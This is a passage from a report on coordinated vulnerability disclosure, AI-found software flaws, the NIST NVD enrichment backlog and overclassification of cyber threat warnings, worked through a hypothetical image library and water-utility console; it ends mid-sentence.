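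CERT/CC then decides whether to take the case. Under its decision guide for coordinators, it can decline the report, track it without doing much, or coordinate. The analyst considers whether the flaw is already public, whether the finder has tried to contact the vendor, and whether the report is credible. The analyst also considers how many vendors are affected, whether they are responding, how useful the flaw would be to attackers, and whether it could endanger the public. The flaw in Tarn, the image library, is a strong case for coordination because its maintainers don't answer and a water utility depends on it. CERT/CC has much less reason to get involved if a flaw affects one product and its maker responds.

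Next, someone has to reproduce the flaw by building the right version of the software, running the test file and seeing whether the claimed fault appears. A crash can be quick to confirm, but it takes longer to establish what an attacker could do with it. Models are less reliable at judging this than at finding real flaws. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had reported as high or critical severity. They found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were that serious, so the model had overrated nearly a third of the real ones.

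The analyst also has to check whether someone has already reported the same flaw. Two reports may describe one bug through different crashes, and Anthropic has had trouble recognizing duplicates among its own findings. By November it had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 ledger entries as duplicates of its other findings. In October it had counted nearly 5,000 unverified reports sent directly to maintainers who wanted them in bulk, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The November dashboard lists only 3,225 direct reports, which Anthropic says is because it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Maintainers had probably received more than a thousand reports of bugs that Anthropic had already reported to them.

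In the ledger, "duplicate" means a repeat of another Anthropic finding, so VulnCheck seems to misread the duplicates when it treats them as evidence that other people are finding and fixing the bugs first. Bugs already known elsewhere come under "withdrawn", a category of 419 entries that also covers retractions and edited records. Outsiders do sometimes find bugs before Anthropic, however. In an earlier post, VulnCheck pointed to patches that predated Anthropic's reports, and to a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

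Once the analyst is satisfied that the flaw is real and new, the remaining work is to find every affected vendor, agree on a date and publish. If only one vendor is affected, this may take a few emails.

### Flaws that many vendors share

CERT/CC used to handle cases involving several vendors by email, with an analyst relaying messages between them. In 2020 it opened VINCE, a web platform where the finder, the analysts and the vendors can work on the same case. Vendors can talk to each other, read the draft advisory and state whether their products are affected. This saves the analyst a lot of relaying, but someone still has to work out which vendors to invite. The console makers are the ones who know that their products contain Tarn, and they have no reason to mention it until they hear about the flaw. To find the few vendors who are affected, CERT/CC may have to tell many who aren't, and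 any of them could leak the news.

Vultron, a protocol that Allen Householder of CERT/CC designed for cases with many parties, has a model that helps to explain why these cases are so hard. It describes the state of a case with six yes-or-no questions:

- Does the vendor know about the flaw?
- Is a fix ready?
- Have users deployed the fix?
- Does the public know about the flaw?
- Is there a public exploit, meaning working attack code?
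- Has anyone observed attacks?

The answers to the first three questions can only change to "yes" in order, because a vendor can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about and users can't deploy a fix that doesn't exist. That leaves four possible combinations instead of eight. The other three questions allow all eight, so a case with one vendor can be in 4 × 8 = 32 states.

When there are several vendors, each has its own answers to the first three questions, but they all share the answers to the last three. With n vendors there are 4ⁿ × 8 possible states, which is 128 for two vendors and 8,192 for five. The analyst has to pick one publication date for vendors who may be at very different stages, though nobody has to plan for every possible state.

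Suppose five companies make consoles that contain Tarn. Three have a fix ready, one is still testing, and one has never replied. If CERT/CC publishes now, customers of the first three can protect themselves, but customers of the other two have nothing to install. If it waits, the first three must either hold back a finished fix or release it and risk revealing the flaw. Under Vultron, the embargo should end for everyone as soon as the public knows about the flaw, an exploit is public or attacks begin. Publishing is therefore not safe until the slowest company has a fix, but a careless company may let the news out sooner.

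The more vendors a case involves, the less likely they are all to be ready by a fixed deadline. If each vendor independently has a 90% chance of meeting CERT/CC's 45-day deadline, the chance that all of them meet it is 59% for five vendors and 12% for 20. A fixed deadline is therefore very likely to leave some users exposed when a case involves many vendors. Without a deadline, though, one unresponsive vendor could delay the warning indefinitely.

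AI may well make such cases more common, because a model that finds a mistake in one project can look for the same mistake in thousands of others. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* states that when a pattern affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before the finding becomes public. This is sensible, but it means holding a very large number of conversations in parallel.

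### Invalid reports

The best-known example of bad reports overwhelming a project is curl, a free data-transfer tool used in a huge range of software and devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security submissions were AI "slop", meaning reports that a model had written and nobody had checked. Only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be real vulnerabilities.

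curl's security team had seven members. Stenberg wrote that three or four of them looked at each report, each spending between half an hour and three hours on it. A worthless report could therefore take up between 1.5 and 12 hours of the team's time, while the sender might have spent a minute on it. From 2019 until January 2026, curl paid rewards for genuine vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to send speculative reports.

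AI was also helping curl by then. In the fall of 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible problems he had found with AI code-analysis tools. The list led to about 50 fixes, mostly for ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, and Stenberg was enthusiastic. The results seem to have depended on the tools and on the person using them.

Models have since become much better at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that they found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. It argues that maintainers used to receive mostly slop and now receive high-quality reports, and links to a message on a Linux mailing list as an example.

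OSS Scanner, the service that this post announced, sends a project the model's reports without human review. Its first published results at curl were unimpressive. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had received 34 reports, of which they rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to assess nine. They had therefore rejected about three quarters of the reports they assessed, whereas outside firms confirm 94% of the findings they review.

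The two figures measure slightly different things. The firms count a bug as real even if the maintainer sees no security risk in it, and some of the 19 reports curl rejected may have described ordinary bugs worth fixing. Maintainers and other researchers have also searched curl's code for years, so a model has fewer serious flaws to find there than in most projects. Still, the security team had to deal with all 19 reports, and a well-written report with a plausible explanation may take longer to reject than the obvious slop of 2025 did.

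### More valid reports than maintainers can fix

Better models reduce the number of invalid reports, but they make it easier to send a project more valid ones than it can handle. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic reported that a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks to patch on average. That figure is probably too low, because only 75 of the 530 such bugs it had reported by then had a patch, and the ones that take longest were not yet in the average.

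Suppose Tarn's two volunteers can fix four flaws a month and receive six valid reports a month. The backlog grows by two a month, so after three months it reaches six, which is a month and a half of work. If the volunteers take reports in order, new ones will miss a 45-day deadline from then on. New reports would start missing a 30-day deadline after two months and a 90-day deadline after six. The volunteers can fix the worst flaws first, but then the minor ones wait even longer. Checking reports faster doesn't help, since it only brings valid reports to the volunteers sooner.

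Anthropic is nevertheless shortening its deadlines. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces the company's 90-day limit with 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days, and Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for flaws that can't be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure. Anthropic argues that 90 days made sense when a flaw was likely to stay private for months, but that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

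The argument is plausible, although Anthropic gives no figures for how often this happens. Its own duplicates offer some indirect support, since they suggest that similar models keep finding the same bugs, and an attacker may have a similar model. But a shorter deadline protects users only if it leads to a faster patch. It may do that at a company with paid engineers. Tarn's volunteers can't work three times as fast just because the deadline is a third as long, so more of Tarn's flaws will probably become public without a fix. Anthropic itself had missed the old limit. In November it still hadn't disclosed some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

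The same update moves work to coordinators. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will now aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Its November figures include 1,452 reported flaws that no maintainer had acknowledged. Some of those reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have patched some of the flaws without replying. But if half of them went to CERT/CC, it would receive more than 700 cases from one company, each with a maintainer who is already hard to reach. CERT/CC would have to decline many of them or let them wait.

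AI companies can probably help maintainers most by taking on more of the work themselves. Anthropic includes a patch or workaround where it can, and its policy is to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings. In its run on Linux, OpenAI generated a patch for every flaw it validated, and it describes the maintainers as moving quickly. But Linux has many paid developers, so the same may not be true of a project like Tarn.

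Pacing reports is easier on maintainers, but it leaves the AI company holding a growing stock of unreported flaws while other people's models improve. The help also doesn't always go where it is most needed. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* is for established projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That condition is reasonable for a service that sends unchecked reports, but it excludes projects whose few volunteers don't respond to reports.

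## Cataloguing flaws and the US database backlog

CNAs have kept publishing CVE records as people have discovered more flaws. NIST, which adds the details that scanners need, fell behind in February 2024 and has not caught up.

### How a CNA issues an identifier

When a finder asks for an identifier, the CNA can reserve one before the details are final, so the people working on the fix have a name for the flaw. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the CNA follows a decision tree to check that the problem belongs on the list, and counting rules to decide how many records it needs. If Tarn, the image library, has the same mistake in its code for two image formats, the CNA has to decide whether that is one vulnerability or two. Each record's description gives the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. A vendor that doubts the flaw is real can challenge the record, which may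 then get a "disputed" tag.

*CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) found that the average time between reserving an identifier and publishing the record fell from more than 400 days in 2013 to about 33 in 2024. Some of that wait is deliberate because of embargoes.

The CVE list used to miss many vulnerabilities. The number of records rose sharply after 2016, when MITRE handed more of the work to CNAs, so part of the growth since then probably reflects better coverage. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) describes a flaw that developers patched in April 2015 but that had no public record until May 2018. In another case, the person who reported a flaw didn't know how to request an identifier. In *VDB Woes* (2026), the security blogger Jericho writes that missing vulnerabilities are still among the most common complaints about CVE and the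 NVD.

The list has also gained flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog looked at 55 CVE records from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The fake records still reached the NVD, one with the maximum severity score of 10.

### What NIST adds to a record

An NVD analyst first labels the record's references by type, such as a vendor's advisory, and searches the web for more. The analyst then picks a weakness type from a shortened version of the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of the mistakes behind vulnerabilities. Tarn's flaw would be an "out-of-bounds write". Next, the analyst adds a severity score, if nobody has supplied one, and lists the products the flaw affects. A second analyst checks the result before NIST publishes it.

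The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 the analyst answers eight questions:

- Can the attacker strike over a network?
- How difficult is the attack?
- Does the attacker need an account on the system?
- Does a user have to do something first?
- Can the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component?
- How badly does the attack affect confidentiality?
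- How badly does it affect integrity?
- How badly does it affect availability?

A formula turns the answers into a score, and small differences in the answers can change the severity rating. Suppose Tarn's flaw is easy to exploit and gives the attacker full control. If an employee has to open a malicious file on the console, the score is 7.8, or "high". If the console automatically loads images from the network, the score is 9.8, or "critical". A short description may not make clear which is true. When information is missing or contradictory, NIST assumes the worst case, so a vague record can get a higher score from NIST than from the vendor.

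The product statement uses another standard, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which gives every product a name that software can read. NIST keeps the dictionary of these names, and the analyst has to add any missing product before writing the statement. In its *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General estimated that scores and product statements take up 80% of the time NIST spends on enrichment, with product statements alone taking more than half.

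### How a scanner misses a flaw

OpenCVE, a service that tracks new CVE records, gives the example of Log4j, a widely used logging library from the Apache foundation. Its CPE name begins `cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:*`. The "a" stands for application, "apache" is the vendor, "log4j" is the product, and the asterisk means every version.

Many scanners compare such names with a list of installed software. Suppose the water utility's console is called PumpView, and its maker has announced that versions before 4.2 contain the flawed copy of Tarn. Once NIST adds a statement covering those versions, a scanner that finds version 4.1 on the utility's network raises an alert.

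Without the statement, the scanner raises no alert, and the utility sees what it would see if PumpView had no flaw. The NVD record's description may mention PumpView, but a scanner that matches only CPE names doesn't use the description. Scanners that test the software directly or use the vendor's own data can still find the flaw. A missing severity score is less dangerous because the flaw still appears on the list.

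### How the backlog formed

NIST relied almost entirely on one contractor for enrichment, under a contract reserved for small businesses. In January 2021 a larger company bought the contractor, which made the contractor ineligible for renewal. NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a replacement before February 2024, but they didn't have a new contract until May 2024. Enrichment almost stopped between February and May. The new analysts weren't fully trained until November.

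The NVD ran short of money at the same time. CISA had paid nearly $3.8 million toward it in the 2023 fiscal year, about half of the NVD's budget, and didn't renew the payment for 2024.

NIST announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June, so it would have had to enrich 3,250 a month on top of all the new ones. The inspectors put the total at about 6,200 a month. NIST never enriched more than 5,000 in any month the inspectors reviewed, and the inspectors estimated that even a fully trained team working on nothing else would have enriched only 5,300. By the end of 2025 the backlog was over 27,000.

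NIST could have used data from CISA, which started its own enrichment program in May 2024. But the NVD's software couldn't show that a score came from another organization, and NIST didn't want CISA's work to look like NIST's. NIST didn't fix the software until March 2025.

NIST accepted all the recommendations but called the evaluation unfair. It pointed out that its laboratory budget had fallen by about $20 million between 2023 and 2024, and that it had found one-time money for the NVD in both 2024 and 2025. Its lawyers also complained that the inspectors ignored the spread of AI and the rapid growth in discovered vulnerabilities. AI doesn't explain why a contract lapsed, and the big jump in AI-found flaws came two years after the lapse. But the number of new records rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, which helps explain why NIST couldn't catch up.

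### The April 2026 policy

On April 15, two weeks after the inspectors finished their draft, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to enrich everything. It had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and had still lost ground. It now gives priority to three classes:

- **Exploited flaws**, meaning those in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers are already using. NIST aims to enrich these within one business day of their addition to the catalog.
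- **Flaws in software that the federal government uses.**
- **Flaws in critical software**, as a 2021 executive order defines it. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* lists the types, which include operating systems, web browsers, remote-access tools and backup software. Libraries count in some cases, if one of these products needs them to run.

Everything else still gets an NVD entry, labeled "Not Scheduled". NIST gave the same label to all backlogged records from before March 1, 2026, and will return to them only "as resources allow". Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one, and no longer reanalyzes a record after every change.

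Whether Tarn's flaw qualifies depends on who else uses the library. If a major browser includes the library, NIST may well treat the flaw as critical. If the flaw affects only a few thousand niche products like PumpView, and no federal agency runs them, it will probably have to wait.

Evidence since April suggests that priority records are enriched, but with a delay. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examined flaws in the products of companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, published after the project's expansion in June. On September 10, 71% of these flaws had a product statement, and by October 28, 93% did. These are mostly large companies whose products are likely to fall into the priority classes, so the figures don't show what happens to records outside those classes.

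### The arithmetic of the queue

Each month, the backlog grows by the number of new records minus the number that NIST enriches. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 48,171 new records for 2025, or about 4,014 a month. NIST enriched about 3,500 a month. The table compares that year with a hypothetical one in which 10,000 records arrive each month and NIST still enriches about 3,500. The hypothetical is close to the current rate, since *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

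| | 2025 | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| New records per month | 4,014 | 10,000 |
| Enriched per month | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Growth in backlog per month | 514 | 6,500 |
| Growth in backlog per year | about 6,200 | 78,000 |
| Extra wait after one year | 1.8 months | 22 months |

The last row assumes that NIST takes records in the order they arrive. In the hypothetical case, a queue that starts empty on January 1 holds 78,000 records by December 31. A record that arrives then waits 22 months while NIST works through the queue at 3,500 a month. A record that arrives a year later waits 45 months.

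Such a backlog is also very hard to clear. Even if arrivals dropped to 3,000 a month after that first year, NIST would have only 500 a month to spare, and clearing the 78,000 would take 13 years. Seen this way, moving the old backlog to "Not Scheduled" accurately described what was going to happen to most of it anyway.

A priority rule changes which records wait, but not how many. Suppose 30% of the 10,000 monthly arrivals are in a priority class. NIST can enrich all 3,000 of them and 500 of the other 7,000. The remaining 6,500 join the backlog each month, where a record may never reach an analyst. If the priority share rises to 40%, NIST can enrich only 3,500 of the 4,000 priority records and none of the others. The priority backlog then grows by 500 a month, about as fast as the whole backlog grew in 2025.

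The rule therefore works only while priority records stay below 35% of arrivals. At 20,000 arrivals a month the limit would be 17.5%, so the rule can fail even if the mix of flaws stays the same. The priority share may well rise, because AI research programs concentrate on sensitive code, much of which NIST counts as critical. Bursts are a problem too. O'Flaherty links to a report that Microsoft's October update fixed 1,411 flaws. If each had a new record, processing them would take NIST more than eight working days at its 2025 pace.

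Between February 2024 and December 2025, 226 exploited flaws entered the KEV catalog before NIST had analyzed them, or about ten a month. NIST enriched 34% of these late, by the inspectors' own standard of one weekday. A shortage of capacity can't be the main reason, because NIST had room for thousands of records a month. The inspectors found that NIST's procedure identified which records to put first but set no deadline for finishing them.

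NIST can also raise its capacity by doing less for each record. Product statements take more than half of the time, and scores and statements together take 80%, so scoring takes less than 30%. Dropping scoring would raise capacity from 3,500 records a month to at most 5,000, which is half of the 10,000.

### Severity scores from CNAs and CISA

By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organizations in the CVE Program included severity scores in their records. NIST officials told the inspectors that these scores might be biased. Vendors have a reason to play down their own flaws, but NIST gave no evidence that they do.

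*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that the gap between CNAs' scores and the NVD's has narrowed since January 2025, possibly because CNAs now write better descriptions. On the paper's measure of divergence, the median for Samsung's mobile division fell from 2 to 1. The median for VulDB, a private vulnerability database that is also a CNA, stayed at 3.

Some disagreement in scoring flaws is unavoidable. Commerce's inspectors had three of their own cybersecurity specialists score a sample of flaws, with two scoring each flaw. Both specialists gave the same eight answers for only 8 of 69 flaws, or 12%. Two people who agreed on each answer 77% of the time would agree on all eight about 12% of the time, if the answers were independent. The test doesn't measure NIST's accuracy, because NVD analysts get months of training and a colleague checks their scores.

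The inspectors concluded that NIST should stop duplicating scores that already exist. NIST disagreed, arguing that because scoring is inconsistent, one trained team should score everything by the same method. That argument is reasonable for anyone who has to compare flaws from many vendors. It is a weaker reason to spend scarce time on rescoring, which doesn't help a scanner that can't identify the affected product.

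CISA's enrichment program, Vulnrichment, also supplies scores, weakness types and a judgment of how urgently organizations should act. NIST and CISA duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times up to December 2025, sometimes through the same contractor. The inspectors put the waste at about $200,000, or less than $10 each time. Users lost more in December 2024, when CISA stopped writing product statements, partly because they took so long. That left NIST as the only government source of the data from which the water utility would have learned about PumpView.

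### Open-source package data

Open-source software can be checked for known flaws without CPE. OSV, a free database that Google launched in 2021, collects advisories from many open-source projects and security teams. Its records identify a package by the name programmers use to install it and list the affected versions, or sometimes the exact code changes that introduced and fixed the flaw. A tool can compare these records directly with a software project's list of packages, without waiting for NIST.

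PumpView's maker could use OSV to learn that it is shipping a vulnerable copy of Tarn. OSV wouldn't help the utility much, because it doesn't cover commercial products like PumpView, and the utility may have no list of the packages inside. OSV also depends on somebody publishing an advisory with the correct affected versions.

### Enrichment by language models

Language models can label weakness types fast enough to keep up with new flaws. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) timed three people with security knowledge and an AI agent on this task. The people averaged 251 seconds per flaw and the agent averaged 61.7. In a simulation that began with the late-2025 labeling backlog of 27,000 records, one person fell further behind, while one agent working the same hours cleared the backlog within a few months. An agent running nonstop could label about 42,000 records a month. The paper still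 recommends human oversight, and labeling weakness types is only a small part of cataloguing a flaw.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed and mostly concerns older models, so current ones may well do better. *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) reviews several tests of severity scoring. In one, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was off by an average of 0.61 points even after seeing 24 examples. Simpler models did better when they had enough past scores to learn from. In another test, language models were better than the simpler methods at judging how an attack works but worse at judging the damage.

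These error rates are hard to interpret because the human scores used for comparison aren't reliable. The Commerce inspectors tried an AI model on their own sample and found about as much inconsistency as among their specialists. Tests can also overstate a model's accuracy if it has already seen the answers. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) avoids this by training on older records and testing on newer ones.

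A more basic weakness is that a model that reads only the description can give an invented flaw a sensible score if it is well described. If such a model had enriched JFrog's 54 fake records, they would have looked more credible. An automated system also needs to check that the product and the faulty code exist, which takes more work than scoring.

These studies test how well models assign severity scores and weakness types, which CNAs and CISA often supply already. The bottleneck is product statements, which list the affected products and versions, and there is less evidence on how well models write them. A wrong statement can be worse than a missing one. If a model lists PumpView 4.2 as the last affected version when 4.3 is also vulnerable, a utility running 4.3 gets no alert, and nobody has a reason to check the record again.

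NIST has built a workflow of AI agents for enrichment and begun using it at the NVD, according to its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026). According to *Shaping the NVD for the Future*, NIST is also updating the CPE standard and developing a tool called V-etalon, which it hopes will eventually help evaluate vulnerability information.

### The dispute over priorities

NIST's case for prioritizing is mostly practical, since it was already working faster than ever and the gap was still growing. Flaws outside the priority classes may be serious for whoever runs the affected software, but NIST argues that they generally pose less risk to the country. The low rate of exploitation supports prioritizing, since Google's figures for 2026 suggest that attackers use only about one new flaw in 400, which would mean that most enrichment goes to flaws nobody exploits. Prioritizing also gives NIST time to build better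 tools.

Just Security's *NIST Can’t Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* (2026) argues against the policy, comparing a focus on exploited flaws to calling a lifeguard after a swimmer has drowned. The comparison is unfair to the policy as a whole, since two of its three classes don't require a flaw to have been exploited. The argument about inequality is stronger. A bank can buy the missing data from a private company, but a rural hospital or a small water utility often can't, and commercial databases cover what their customers pay for. Ruben Bos makes a similar complaint in *Two Months In* (2026), arguing that security teams have built their automation around NIST's data. His company sells a replacement for that data, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

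Emailing NIST is little help to small organizations. The utility would have to know that the PumpView record exists before it could request enrichment, and it was relying on the scanner for that information.

A Just Security article proposes that Congress restore full enrichment and tie the NVD's funding to the number of new records, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars a year. That cost seems about right. The article puts the NVD's staff at 21 analysts, so each enriched about 2,000 records in 2025, or eight per working day. At that rate, 120,000 records a year would take 60 analysts. Tripling the NVD's budget, which was about $7.6 million in 2023, would add about $15 million a year. That is cheap for a database with about 300,000 daily users, but hiring and training took NIST most of 2024, and the number of records has more than doubled since last year.

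It would be better still if vendors wrote the product statements, because they know which versions of their own software are vulnerable, and each would have to deal only with its own flaws. Some already try, but the inspectors found that even large organizations struggle with NIST's format, so analysts have to redo their work. Vendors have also had to email their additions to the CPE dictionary for analysts to process by hand. NIST is developing a console that would let vendors submit entries in a format it accepts. CISA's new framework for the CVE Program, which O'Flaherty describes, is also meant to make records more accurate from the start. Neither would help much with Tarn, because its two volunteers don't answer their email.

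## Overclassification

Some warnings never reach a public database or an ISAC because the agency that holds them has classified them. Overclassification means marking information more secret than its content requires. But even a correctly classified warning is useless to the people it concerns if they aren't allowed to read it.

### How a warning becomes too secret to send

Suppose a US intelligence agency has secretly gained access to a server that a foreign hacking group uses. One of the agency's analysts finds the internet address from which the group is breaking into PumpView consoles. Any victim could find this address in its own logs. But if the agency published it, the group might realize that somebody has access to its server, so the agency marks the analyst's report top secret.

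Anyone who reuses the information normally has to keep the label. If an analyst in another department copies the address into one line of a ten-page briefing, the whole briefing may become top secret too. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Reducing Over-Classification Act* (2010) describes this as common. To remove the label, the analyst's department has to ask the agency that wrote the report. That agency could lose its access to the server if it agrees, and it gains very little if a water utility stays safe.

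To read the briefing, someone at the utility would need a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the contents. Few people in private companies get a clearance for this purpose. The Department of Homeland Security authorized 1,394 between 2021 and 2024, and the FBI authorized or began processing another 101, according to IC OIG and its earlier review, the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2023). By comparison, more than 3,000 electricity, oil and gas operators are eligible for just one of the Department of Energy's sharing programs. If every new clearance had gone to a different operator, about half of them would still have had none. (Some employees have clearances from other work.)

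Clearances let staff see a malicious address on a classified network, but the firewall that could block it is on an unclassified one. In both reviews, the Commerce and Justice departments reported that agencies had no way to move indicators from classified systems to unclassified ones, so even federal agencies with cleared staff couldn't use some of what they received.

Intelligence reports may also hide the names of American companies. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (September 2023) describes how Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officials could read that attackers had targeted a transport company but had difficulty getting its name, without which they couldn't warn it.

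### Summaries, short-term access and secret feeds

The simplest workaround is to write an unclassified version that leaves out the source. A Treasury office does this for banks, and the department's intelligence staff check the text before it is shared. Labeling each paragraph with its own classification level makes this easier because an editor can see which parts to cut.

The editor may cut too much when declassifying a report. Treasury told inspectors for the 2025 review that declassified information often arrived without context. An address without context is as hard to act on as the AIS indicators that participants complained about. Summaries probably work better for vulnerabilities, since "update PumpView to version 4.2" is useful advice even if the utility never learns who discovered the flaw or how.

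The FBI can also give someone from a company short-term access to classified information after an abbreviated background check. This works for a decision one executive can make, such as taking the consoles offline. It is much less useful for sharing a list of 500 addresses, because the executive can't pass the list to whoever runs the firewall. Neither review gives the number of people who have received this access.

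CISA tried a third approach, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, which checked companies' network traffic against classified indicators. Only about 15 organizations were taking part in October 2022. CISA officials told GAO that the agency had stopped adding classified indicators during the pandemic, and it closed the service in December 2023. According to IC OIG, CISA concluded that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than their assumed successes justified. The service was unlikely to look like good value with so few participants, but the result is still a strong reason to prefer warnings that don't need to be secret.

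### The Traffic Light Protocol

Sometimes a sender only wants to stop unclassified information from spreading too far. The Traffic Light Protocol, which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains, has four main labels for this:

- **Red:** only the individual recipients may see the information.
- **Amber:** recipients may share it, where necessary, within their own organization and with its clients. A stricter version excludes the clients.
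- **Green:** recipients may share it within their community, but not publicly.
- **Clear:** anyone may share it.

Recipients don't need a clearance or a secure room to receive a red or amber message. The protocol relies on trust, and a sender who discovers a leak can stop sending. The utility can share an amber alert about PumpView with its own operators, but it has to ask the sender before warning the utility in the next town.

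Senders can restrict unclassified information too tightly as well. In 2013, the DoD Office of Inspector General found several cases where inaccurate handling labels could have restricted sharing unnecessarily. An industry council told GAO that American infrastructure companies with operations abroad couldn't always get information marked "For Official Use Only", a government label for sensitive but unclassified material.

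### What the audits measured

Congress passed the *Reducing Over-Classification Act* (2010) after concluding that overclassification hinders accurate and timely information sharing. Its evidence was mostly testimony and concerned terrorism rather than computer security. The 9/11 Commission had found that agencies ran clear risks by sharing information and got few rewards for it. In 2007, police and local officials told a House committee that classification made it harder for them to work with the federal government.

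The law allowed agencies to consider accurate classification when awarding cash bonuses, and it required their inspectors general to evaluate them twice, by 2013 and by 2016. CIGIE's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019) covers 13 of these inspectors. Five found instances of overclassification in the first round and three in the second. None reported in either round that an agency had rewarded accurate classification or punished bad classification, so the incentives that worried the 9/11 Commission had probably not changed much.

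It is harder to find out how common overclassification is. For GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), auditors examined 111 classified documents from five offices under the Secretary of Defense and questioned the classification of 29, or 26%. They hadn't chosen the documents at random, so the percentage may not hold for the rest of the department. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General sampled 49 documents and found no misclassification in the 16 it could check. It lacked the clearances to see the sources of the other 33.

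Many of these audits also checked whether labels followed the rules, which is different from whether the information needed to be secret. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2016) recalled finding 59 marking errors in an earlier sample of 372 documents. The Federation of American Scientists' *IG Says Homeland Security Secrecy Program is in Good Shape* objected that the inspectors had not allowed for information that qualified for classification but didn't need to be classified.

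This helps to explain an apparent contradiction in the joint reviews of the 2015 sharing law. For the 2023 review, inspectors interviewed officials, tested examples of shared information from 2021 and 2022, and judged that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had classified it properly. Yet in the same review, officials at Defense and ODNI complained of overclassification, and Treasury officials warned that it could significantly delay or halt the analysis of indicators. The inspectors would judge the address from the hackers' server to be properly classified, because its label matches its source, but the water utility still wouldn't receive it.

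In the 2023 review, inspectors at four of the seven agencies hadn't reached a conclusion on whether shared information was properly classified. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) overstates the result when it summarizes the review as finding that agencies had properly classified all of it.

The intended recipients of government warnings have complained for years about limited access to classified information. Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010) describes a survey in which only 27% of 56 industry representatives said that the government gave them timely and actionable warnings to a great or moderate extent. They also reported a lack of clearances and of access to classified information. In 2023, 13 of the 21 organizations that GAO consulted named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as a problem, tying it with a lack of money and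 staff as the most common complaint. Nine of the 13 were federal agencies. These are the opinions of small groups, but they come from both government and industry.

None of these reviews measures how much delay classification causes or counts the warnings that agencies never sent because of it. They describe some long delays. The FBI shared information about October 2021 attacks on election officials in March 2022, and Treasury's security center received some information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers were active. But the reviews don't attribute either delay to classification, and slow investigation or writing could have caused them.

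### The case for secrecy

If the hacking group learns that someone is reading its server, it will move to another one. The agency then loses every later warning from that source, which could be worth far more than the first. In the 2023 review, the Justice and Defense departments reported that some agencies held back information because sharing it might jeopardize ongoing operations.

In July 2022 the FBI got inside the network of the ransomware group Hive and captured the keys that unlocked its victims' files. The FBI gave victims the keys but didn't announce the operation until January 2023. An announcement in July could have led Hive to change its system, leaving later victims without keys. The FBI was able to keep helping victims because it shared the keys without revealing how it got them.

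Marking information too low can also do harm. Nextgov's *Pentagon's classification system lacks consistency, IG finds* (2022) reports that incomplete classification guides increase the risk of errors in both directions, including disclosures that help attackers. A good guide would reduce both kinds of error. It could state, for instance, that an address victims can already see in their logs is unclassified once the source has been removed. The agency would still have to judge whether publishing the address so soon would reveal the source.

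### Flaws the government keeps for itself

An agency that finds a software flaw may want to keep it secret so that it can break into other people's computers. US agencies settle this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) is the first to find the flaw in Tarn, the image library inside PumpView. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes what happens next:

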